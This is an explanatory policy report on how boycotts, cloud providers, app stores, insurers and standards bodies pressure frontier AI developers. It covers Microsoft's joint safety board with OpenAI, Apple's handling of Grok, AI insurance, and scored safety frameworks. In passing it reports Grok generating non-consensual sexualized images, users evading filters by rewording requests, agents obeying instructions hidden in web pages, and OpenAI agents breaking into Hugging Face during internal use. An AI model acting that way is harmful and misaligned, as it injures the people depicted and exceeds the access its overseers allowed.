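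Uninstalling an app does not cancel a subscription, and OpenAI did not publish the number of cancellations. QuitGPT's organizers said that 1.5 million people had taken part by early March and later said 2.5 million, but they counted people who had only signed a pledge or shared the campaign. If all 2.5 million had been paying $20 a month and had canceled permanently, OpenAI would have lost 5 percent of its subscribers and $600 million a year, but the real loss was probably much smaller.

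The boycott also seems to have been brief. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and about 50 million subscribers on February 27, and gave about the same totals at the end of March. These figures are too round to show the loss of a million subscribers, and new subscribers could have replaced those who left, but they do rule out a lasting mass departure. The boycott also did not stop OpenAI's March funding round.

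The boycott could still have influenced OpenAI's decision to revise its contract. The company made the change on March 2, two days after uninstalls jumped, when its managers could not yet know how many people would leave or for how long.

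## Cloud providers and app stores: the case that suppliers can say no

People who switched from ChatGPT to Claude on their phones that weekend downloaded it from Apple's or Google's app store, and Claude ran mostly in data centers belonging to a few cloud companies. Some observers think these suppliers have more power over developers than any other outsider. Few firms can provide enough computing power for a frontier developer, and only two control what most people can install on a phone. All of them already set rules for their customers. If Amazon rented computing power only to developers that accepted outside testing, or Apple rejected chatbots whose makers published no test results, those terms would work as safety rules without any new law.

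Suppliers can also act quickly. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Google and Apple removed Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it, within about three days. Parler took about a month to get back online with another host. Apple readmitted it that spring, after Parler agreed to hide hate speech from iPhone users. But Parler was a small customer that Amazon could easily afford to lose.

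### Where a supplier can step in

Cloud companies rent computing power to developers for training and running models, and they host finished models in catalogs, such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry, for their own customers to use. They have much more control over the catalogs.

Cloud providers and app stores both have terms of service. Cloud companies typically forbid illegal content and attacks on other people's systems, and they reserve the right to suspend customers who break the rules. In September 2025, for example, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit from some cloud and AI services after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance. These terms contain little about how a developer should test a model for severe risks. A company that only rents out computing power also can't easily see what a developer is training, and developers prefer it that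 way because several of their cloud providers are also competitors.

Before adding a model to its catalog, a cloud company can test it and refuse to list it. It can also filter the model's inputs and outputs. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that it used separate AI models to check users' requests and the answers they received for harmful content. It had turned this filter on by default for Meta's Llama 2. The filter protected people who used Llama 2 through Microsoft, but anyone could download the model and run it elsewhere without the filter.

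App stores review each new version of an app before users can get it. They can reject an update, which leaves the old version in place, or remove the app.

### The safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI

In 2021 Microsoft, then OpenAI's only cloud provider, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with the company. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a new product. Staff from both companies then prepared a file for the board on the model's risks and how they had tested and reduced them. Microsoft says the board reviewed several models, including GPT-4, and that Microsoft separately reviewed each product it built on them. No other cloud company is publicly known to have had such a formal say in the release of a frontier model.

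In late 2022 Microsoft itself bypassed the board, testing an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the required review. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft denied that it had used an OpenAI model, then confirmed his account a few days later. OpenAI's directors had not known about the test either. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes The New Yorker's report that one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about "the breach" from an employee as she was leaving an OpenAI board meeting. Sam Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing.

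The safety board did not approve everything. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors that winter that the board had cleared three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had cleared only one. Still, a joint review by two companies that both want to release a product depends on one being willing to stop the other. Microsoft hoped to use GPT-4 to take search users from Google, so it had at least as much reason to hurry as OpenAI did.

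Microsoft had also used its position to limit OpenAI's choices in 2019, when it agreed to invest $1 billion and supply the company's computing power. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-minded competitor comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help that competitor. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made protecting this promise his top safety demand for the deal. The New Yorker reports that as the deal was closing, he found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, though Altman says he doesn't remember this.

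### Grok in Microsoft's catalog

Microsoft was more careful with xAI. In May 2025, Microsoft began offering Grok 3 in a version more restricted than the Grok on Musk's social network X. That July, Grok praised Hitler on X, and xAI released Grok 4 a day later. The Verge reported that Microsoft's tests of Grok 4 had gone badly and that Microsoft was offering it only to selected customers in a private preview. Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all its cloud customers in late September, with Microsoft's own content filter on by default.

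The review delayed Grok 4 on Microsoft's cloud by almost three months, but xAI was selling the model directly the whole time. xAI trains its models in its own data centers, so it needed Microsoft only to reach more business customers. Microsoft's caution protected those customers and had no visible effect on the Grok that people used on X.

### Claude after the Pentagon's ban

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, so Pete Hegseth's February 2026 announcement barred them from doing business with Anthropic. Following it strictly would have required them to stop renting computing power to Anthropic, which would have threatened the company's whole business, not just its government sales.

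In the first week of March, all three said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Microsoft also filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. The suppliers said no to the government rather than to Anthropic, which helped Anthropic keep its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to do so. Amazon and Google were already large investors in Anthropic. Microsoft had agreed the previous November to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Google was probably motivated more by keeping a customer than by principle, since it soon signed its own classified deal with weaker limits.

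### Grok's sexualized images and the app stores

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs if they posted a request such as "remove her clothes". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, sampled more than 20,000 Grok images and found that over half showed people in minimal clothing and that 2 percent appeared to show minors, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026).

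On January 9, 2026, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until Musk dealt with the problem. They pointed out that the stores' rules prohibited such images. They also complained that the companies had quickly removed apps that let users report the movements of immigration agents when the Trump administration objected (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Five days later, 28 advocacy groups made a similar request to Google (UltraViolet, *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026)).

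Neither store removed the apps, but Apple privately pressured xAI. Apple described this in a letter to the senators, which NBC News obtained in April and 9to5Mac quoted in *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. Apple had found that both apps broke its rules and told the developers to write a plan for better moderation. It rejected their first update to Grok as too weak. It then accepted a revised version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app. It approved Grok after more changes, calling it "substantially improved". xAI had promised Apple limits on image editing and stronger access controls, according to heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion*. Much less is known about what, if anything, Google asked for.

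Governments were acting during the same weeks:

| January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X and gives it until January 9 to explain itself |
| By 9 | X limits image generation for users who don't pay |
| 10–11 | Indonesia blocks Grok, and Malaysia follows |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X |
| 14 | California's attorney general announces an investigation of xAI. X says Grok's account will no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing, and that it will stop generating such images where they are illegal |
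| 15 | Users can reportedly still make such images in the UK, France and Belgium |
| 30 | Apple tells the senators that it has approved the latest version of Grok |

Ofcom could threaten more than Apple could. It can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue (Ofcom, 2026). In serious cases it can ask a court to force suppliers to act, by ordering payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a site or internet providers to block it. Nobody has published the dates on which Apple rejected Grok's updates, so we cannot tell whether X made its January 14 announcement in response to Apple, the regulators or both.

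The best evidence that Apple had an effect of its own is its second rejection of Grok, after it had accepted X. The law gave Ofcom authority over X as a social network but not over images that people made in the separate Grok app, as Ofcom (2026) explained in February. Apple's rules covered both apps. But Apple wasn't the only source of pressure over the Grok app, since California was investigating xAI itself.

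NBC News found in April that Grok was producing far fewer sexualized images than in January, but still documented dozens of new ones in a single month. Some users could get around the restrictions by rewording their requests, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Oregon and Virginia, which sued xAI's parent company, SpaceX, in November, allege that executives removed standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product, as The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reported. If that is true, xAI may have given up some growth when it tightened the limits, but the states have yet to prove it.

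Apple has been less patient with other developers. In November 2026 it removed Talkie, a Chinese-developed chatbot app with 11 million monthly users, from its store worldwide after reports that its characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). Removing Grok would have been riskier. xAI had been suing Apple since August 2025, alleging that Apple favored ChatGPT in its store, and could have cited a removal as further evidence. Musk also had far more influence in Washington than Talkie's owners.

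Both stores also carried many smaller "nudify" apps, which exist mainly to undress people in photographs. *Broken Promises*, from the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, reports that 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's could do this. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*), and Apple removed several of them within days (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*). That October Apple explicitly banned apps that hide such features behind an ordinary photo editor.

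Sherman (2026) points out in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that Apple's rules already prohibited those apps. Sherman, a campaigner who wants state attorneys general to act against the stores, notes that both still offer Grok. Apple could have removed the 13 apps at any time, and it acted when a public lawyer threatened it. App stores may therefore be better at passing on legal pressure than at setting their own standards.

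### Investors, resellers and rivals

Cloud companies have even more reason than Apple to avoid a fight with a large developer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue. Its suppliers are building data centers because they expect it to pay. OpenAI's suppliers are in the same position. In January 2026, Microsoft reported $625 billion of contracted future revenue, about 45 percent of it from OpenAI. If Microsoft suspended OpenAI over a safety dispute, Microsoft's share price would probably fall immediately.

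The cloud companies also earn money when their customers use Claude through their catalogs, so a delayed model would reduce their sales as well as hurt their investments. Their Anthropic stock carries almost no votes, so their supply contracts are the more obvious place to demand safety measures.

The same companies compete with Anthropic, since Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX all have their own models. If Google told Anthropic to test its next model for six more weeks, Anthropic would suspect that Google wanted the time for Gemini, and antitrust regulators might suspect the same. Google would also need details of the unreleased model to check that the tests had taken place, and Anthropic would be reluctant to share them with a rival.

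### Whether a developer can ignore one supplier

OpenAI depended on Microsoft alone for computing power when the two set up their safety board. It has since signed large contracts with Oracle, Amazon and others, and in October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing business. Microsoft would now find it harder to insist on reviewing OpenAI's models, because OpenAI could run them elsewhere.

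Anthropic has even more suppliers, but if a large one suddenly suspended service, Anthropic would still have to ration Claude or turn customers away. But the supplier would need grounds in the contract, and safety tests that are too short are unlikely to qualify. The supplier could ask for such a clause when it negotiates the next contract, but Anthropic can then take its business to another supplier.

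If all the large providers wrote the same testing requirement into their new contracts, no developer that rents its computing power could avoid it. But each provider, like each buyer in a group that acts together, would be tempted to abandon the agreement, in this case to win a contract worth tens of billions of dollars. Competitors that agree to refuse a customer also risk breaking antitrust law. And the requirement would not cover Google or xAI, which own the data centers where they train their models.

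Apple doesn't have this problem, because American iPhone users have hardly any other way to install an app. But it controls less of a developer's access to customers. People can still open Grok in a browser, and removing the Claude app would have little effect on Anthropic's sales to businesses, most of which connect to the model directly or through a cloud company.

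## Insurers: the case that the price of cover will set safety rules

According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), liability insurance is practically a prerequisite for selling AI models to large companies. If a developer needs a policy, and insurers sell one only to developers that take certain precautions, those precautions become a safety rule. Unlike most buyers of AI models, an insurer also has a reason to care about accidents because it pays when a developer it covers harms somebody else.

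### How an insurer can regulate

An insurer can inspect an applicant before selling it a policy and set the premium according to the risk it finds. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of companies that covers US nuclear plants, inspects each site and adds a surcharge for problems. Insurers can also require precautions. Many cyber insurers, for example, insist on multi-factor authentication. Insurers can exclude losses they don't want to cover. After an accident, they investigate the claim and can refuse to pay if the customer broke the policy's terms.

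The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* that government regulators don't generally have better information than private firms and aren't paid for performance. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives examples of insurers improving safety. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick, and car insurers paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags.

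But insurance can also give a company less reason to prevent accidents, because the insurer pays for them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers reduce harm overall only if their inspections and requirements prevent more harm than the cover encourages.

### When a discount pays for a safeguard

Suppose Larch, the invented developer from the hospital example, buys $100 million of liability cover. Its insurer estimates a 1.5 percent chance each year of a claim for the full amount, so it expects to pay out $1.5 million a year on average. It charges twice that, $3 million, to allow for its costs, its profit and the chance that its estimate is wrong. The premium is 3 percent of the cover, the top of the range Trout gives for typical policies covering technology companies' errors.

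An outside security test before each release would cost Larch $400,000 a year and cut the chance of a claim to 1.2 percent. The insurer would then expect to pay $1.2 million a year in claims, and with the same markup it would charge $2.4 million. Larch would save $600,000 on its premium, or $200,000 after paying for the tests.

If the insurer can't tell whether the test works, it may base the premium on Larch's revenue instead. Larch then pays $3 million whether or not it runs the test, so running it only adds $400,000 to its costs. The discount also doesn't cover the cost of testing if the test delays a product that would earn $1 million a week, because one week's delay costs more than the discount saves.

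The insurer could instead refuse to cover Larch without the test. Larch would then weigh the cost of testing against all the contracts it would lose without insurance, which could be worth far more than $600,000. A requirement can therefore influence a developer much more than a discount can.

Either way, the insurer counts only the losses it would have to pay. If the accident would do $10 billion of damage, cutting its likelihood by 0.3 percentage points is worth $30 million a year to society. But the insurer would pay at most $100 million of that damage, so the most it can offer Larch is still $600,000.

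### The argument for mandatory cover

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, though AIUC did not fund the research. Trout starts from the premise that developers do too little to prevent catastrophes even when they are uninsured. They are racing for market share, and a company that pays for safety research shares much of the benefit with competitors. One developer's disaster could turn the public against all of them, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did with nuclear power, so each is tempted to rely on the caution of the others. The company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout sees much less of a problem with everyday faults, such as a chatbot inventing facts, because customers notice them and competition already pushes developers to fix them.

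The next premise is that insurers don't share these incentives. An insurer isn't competing to develop AI, and regulators make it hold capital against rare losses. If it covers the whole industry, it also benefits from safety research that no single developer wants to pay for.

Trout accepts that insurers often do little to prevent losses, and identifies conditions under which they do more:

- They have a few large customers, so that inspecting each one is worth the expense.
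- They cover catastrophes explicitly and could lose a great deal, so they can't just wait for claims to show them how large the risk is.
- They specialize in the industry. Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, have the best record.
- They have few competitors. Otherwise, after an insurer has paid to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price.
- The law makes the developer pay for harm whether or not it was careless, which lawyers call strict liability. If victims have to prove carelessness, an insurer may find it cheaper to pay for lawyers than for prevention.

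The last premise is that the market won't produce such insurance by itself. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the amount insured. Probably no one would sell cover much above $500 million. Overconfident companies also buy less insurance than they should. The largest companies could use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent and can't discipline it.

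Trout concludes that governments should require each of the few frontier developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, such as a biological weapons attack or the failure of critical infrastructure. Cover from captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, would not count. Ideally the developers would form a mutual, but if they didn't, the government could force insurers to create a joint pool. Trout thinks it would be much worse to require many companies to buy small policies, because insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and give each customer little attention.

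The price of this insurance would hardly affect the largest developers. At a 10 percent premium, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about what Anthropic took in each day in the third quarter of 2026. Trout argues that even crude premiums would discourage companies from expanding too fast, because they rise with the size of the business, but a premium this small would have little effect on Anthropic. The requirement would work mainly because the law would bar developers from operating without a policy, which would let insurers insist on inspections and safeguards.

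Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can make customers pay twice for cover against the same injuries. Many accident victims already have health insurance or similar cover, and companies that also had to insure against those injuries would pass the cost on to customers. Trout wants strict liability only for a narrow set of catastrophes, where paying twice matters less because few people have cover for them.

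### What cyber and nuclear insurance achieved

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors whose criticism Trout tries to answer, think people have greatly exaggerated insurers' ability to regulate. In their view, most of what insurers do only limits the carelessness that insurance causes and doesn't make customers safer than they would be uninsured. But they accept that specialized insurers can be effective.

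Schwarcz has since applied this criticism to AI in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to expand cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would reward companies for good security. The paper reports that this mostly failed. Insurers relied on questionnaires, but a company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication even if some old accounts lacked it. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so improving security did little to lower a company's premium. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, which is harder to inspect and changes faster.

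Supporters of insurance read the same history more favorably. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that cyber insurers have recently begun scanning their customers' systems continuously instead of using a yearly form. Both readings could be right. Multi-factor authentication is cheap, well understood and fairly easy to check, so insurers could spread it even though they couldn't judge a company's security as a whole. There is no equally simple check for whether a model will deceive its users.

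Trout also points out that cyber insurance stayed profitable through the NotPetya attack of 2017, which caused about $3 billion of insured losses. Insurers' losses that year were only about a third of their premiums. But insurers can profit from careless customers by charging them enough, so this doesn't show that the customers became safer.

Nuclear power is better evidence for Trout. A 1981 study worked backward from premiums and found that insurers expected about one serious accident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The government's estimate was one for every 20,000 years. When regulators reviewed the actual accident record in 1992, the insurers' figure was much closer. Insurers had very few accidents to learn from and still priced the risk well, so a lack of data doesn't always prevent good pricing.

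However, American Nuclear Insurers was already covering plant operators before Three Mile Island. The industry's best-known safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, came after the accident. The mutual sells only to the Institute's members and uses the Institute's inspections to set premiums. A 1975 law had already made every operator share the cost of a major accident at any plant, but operators still had not started policing each other. Operators also answer to a federal regulator that can revoke their licenses. No frontier AI developer in the United States needs a comparable license, so the nuclear record provides little evidence of what insurers could do alone.

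### The spread of AI exclusions

For now, many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and the regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Some of the exclusions took effect in January 2026.

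Much of the wording comes from the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy terms. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of its exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover for only the last of these, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work. A lawyer who follows the filings told Jergler that insurers were still deciding how widely to use the exclusions.

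The market hasn't settled on a standard. Most policies don't mention AI, so insurers and customers may end up arguing over who pays, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

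Exclusions can change business conditions quickly. *The coverage gap*, a commentary from April 2026, points out that they take effect when a policy is renewed, without legislation, and that companies in different countries can face identical wording. But a blanket exclusion gives a company no reason to choose a safer model, because it loses its cover whichever model it uses. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should promote good risk management instead. It also notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed mortgage securities they couldn't properly assess, which made those securities more attractive and the crisis worse.

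In September 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026), a plan to reverse that retreat. It recommends a database of AI incidents, a working group of state insurance regulators, licensed outside verifiers, and a government backstop for very large losses, introduced in stages and modeled on the one for nuclear power. Allen mainly worries that companies will adopt AI too slowly if they can't insure it, but the database and the verifiers could still help insurers tell careful developers from careless ones.

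### New cover, and whom it affects

Start-ups such as AIUC, Armilla and Testudo, and the large reinsurer Munich Re, sell policies written for AI. AIUC combines insurance with AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). A company has its agent tested and audited against the standard, and can then use the certificate to reassure customers and obtain cover. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, did this in early 2026. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist hope such policies will reward safe practices as fire insurance once did. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, who founded AIUC, know the developers well, since Dattani sits on the board of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and Kvist used to work at Anthropic. They also profit if companies buy the cover.

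Demand is still weak. The head of CRC Specialty, a large insurance wholesaler, thinks businesses may not pay for AI cover until they have suffered real losses (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*). Trout wrote in 2025 that the new policies covered only small and medium accidents, and that it was "too early to tell" whether they made anyone more careful.

No insurer is publicly known to have changed how a frontier developer trains, tests or releases a model. So far, insurers have affected companies that use AI or build products on other companies' models. A bank that loses its cover for chatbot errors may keep the chatbot away from customers. A start-up that wants a certificate may add filters to its agent or stop it from making payments without approval. These changes don't require Anthropic or OpenAI to alter the underlying model.

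Insurers could influence the developers through these companies. If an agent kept failing its tests because of the model it ran on, the start-up could switch to another developer's model, which would give the first developer a reason to fix the fault. This would be ordinary pressure from customers, with insurers setting the standard. It would probably work best for faults that testers can reproduce, such as an agent obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

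### What OpenAI and Anthropic can insure

Little is public about OpenAI's insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only about two days of OpenAI's current revenue. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had discussed setting aside investors' money for claims and creating a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. According to Trout, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could buy enough cover, because insurers balked at the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against the two companies.

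Anthropic had already faced one such claim. In 2025 it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, for using pirated copies of their books. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not pay the full amount. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, but that condition came from the lawsuit, not from an insurer. The settlement was a heavy cost at the time, but it equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company that can pay claims of this size itself doesn't have to accept an insurer's conditions.

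Sellers also found uncapped indemnities in the prospectus, which are promises to pay some customers' legal losses with no upper limit. Anthropic is therefore acting as an insurer for its own customers. As more insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies, customers have more reason to ask for such promises. Granting more of them could make Anthropic more careful, since it would pay for more of the harm its models cause, but it would also leave outside insurers with less influence.

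The prospectus warns of rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which covers a company's leaders when investors or others sue them. Research that Trout cites found that these insurers often do little to prevent misconduct by the companies they cover, though they may be well placed to ask about safety because directors care about a policy that protects their own money.

### Losses too large to insure

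Under limited liability, a developer's shareholders can't lose more than they invested, and the company can't pay out more than it owns. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once a disaster would bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm would be even larger. The article therefore proposes punitive damages, which courts add to compensation.

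Insurance can raise how much a company can pay, but not by enough to solve this problem. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, and was surprised to conclude that this made little difference to the largest developers. Anthropic could now pay $20 billion from its own cash, so it already has reason to avoid a loss of that size. If a disaster cost $1 trillion, $20 billion of cover would pay for 2 percent of it.

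Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes on which to base a price. The nuclear example shows that they can manage with little data when they know what kind of accident to expect, but they do badly with disasters they haven't imagined. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, they commonly included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. After paying out $32.5 billion, they cut back or stopped offering the cover, and the premium for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold relative to the amount insured. Insurers could similarly charge nothing for the risk of an AI disaster until one happens, then refuse to cover it.

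AI losses may also arrive all at once. An insurer normally survives a large claim because most of its other customers have none, but thousands of businesses may rely on the same model. According to P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb one company's AI failure but not a flaw in a widely used model that produced thousands of claims together. Most existing policies also exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover many of the worst cases.

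Even for smaller losses, a developer needs liability insurance only if a court might make it pay. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, warned that insurance probably won't work without liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) observe in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law California passed in September 2025 requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards but does not focus on who pays for harm. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed directive on AI liability.

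The Trump administration may weaken liability further. In November 2026, officials from its AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage companies to disclose more about AI (Eastland 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). More disclosure could give insurers some of the accident data they lack, but developers who face fewer lawsuits would have less reason to buy insurance.

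## Standards bodies and outside assessors: the case that shared rules change practice

Insurers, buyers and investors that want to reward careful developers first need a definition of "careful." People who think standards matter most point out that whoever writes that definition shapes what everyone else asks for. With a shared rule, a company that already wants to act knows what to do, and outsiders can check whether it did. Buyers can copy the rule into contracts, and a legislature can later turn it into law. The hospitals that buy from Larch could skip weeks of negotiation if they could cite a test procedure that other developers already used.

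But a standards body has little to withhold from a developer. Developers follow its rules when somebody with more leverage, such as a large customer, insists on them, or when they have their own reasons to. Outside assessors can withhold a favorable report, but they need the developer's permission to see most of what they would report on.

### Who writes the rules

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The framework describes how organizations can find, measure and manage risks, but each organization decides how much risk to accept. Companies use it voluntarily, and NIST does not check whether they follow it.

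The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international AI standards through a joint committee. Only countries vote in the committee, but company employees serve in the national delegations and do much of the drafting. In Europe, a joint committee of the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC is writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act. If the EU accepts a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, so they have good reason to influence the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, found in early 2025 that more than half of the CEN-CENELEC committee's members worked for companies or consultancies.

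The European committee writing the standards missed its first deadline, in April 2025. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so a committee that takes years may finish a standard after the models it was written for have been replaced.

Developers also have a faster body of their own, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum publishes guidance on how to test models for severe risks, and its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The members' engineers often know better than anyone else which tests work. But the members fund and govern the forum, so it is unlikely to recommend anything they all dislike.

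### Frontier safety frameworks, from idea to law

The frontier safety framework shows how far a voluntary rule can spread. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as giving significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to build a biological weapon. The developer tests its models for that ability and, if a model has it, must delay release until certain protections are in place.

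OpenAI published its version in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, the Seoul commitments gave the sixteen signatories until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish theirs. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in the first ten days of that February, and xAI published a draft, so the deadline had some effect.

Four more companies have signed the Seoul commitments since the summit. By December 2025, when METR last updated its count, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not kept their promise to publish one, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. The commitments contained no penalty for breaking that promise.

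The commitments in the twelve frameworks also differ. METR found conditions for holding back a release in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Amazon's and xAI's frameworks cover only release, and Cohere's has neither kind of condition. The difference matters because a model can cause harm while only the developer's own staff are using it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

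In September 2025 California turned the voluntary rule into a legal one. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A company that violates its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so the fine is a weak deterrent. Still, the idea went from a small nonprofit to a state law in about two years, which is the best evidence that writing a rule early can produce results later.

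### How the frameworks scored

Working at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues measured how much the twelve frameworks commit their companies to. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area. Two researchers scored every framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and two others reviewed the scores. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The total score combines four equally weighted groups of criteria.

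| What the criteria cover | Median score | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had on each criterion. It is three times the median score. The gap is widest in governance, where a developer could copy good models from other industries without solving any scientific problem. Yet only Anthropic describes in detail an executive role like that of a chief risk officer.

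OpenAI came second overall with 33 percent, followed by G42, an Emirati company, with 24. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. Cohere came last with 8. Almost none of the frameworks describe how the company would discover a kind of danger it hasn't already listed. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk is too much, and they often rely on unmeasurable words such as "severe".

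The benchmark behind these numbers is deliberately demanding, since nuclear operators and airlines have had decades to develop their practices. Small differences in score mean little, and rankings that count other evidence can differ. AI Lab Watch, which counts other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI had also helped G42 write the framework that came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that the researchers had scored.

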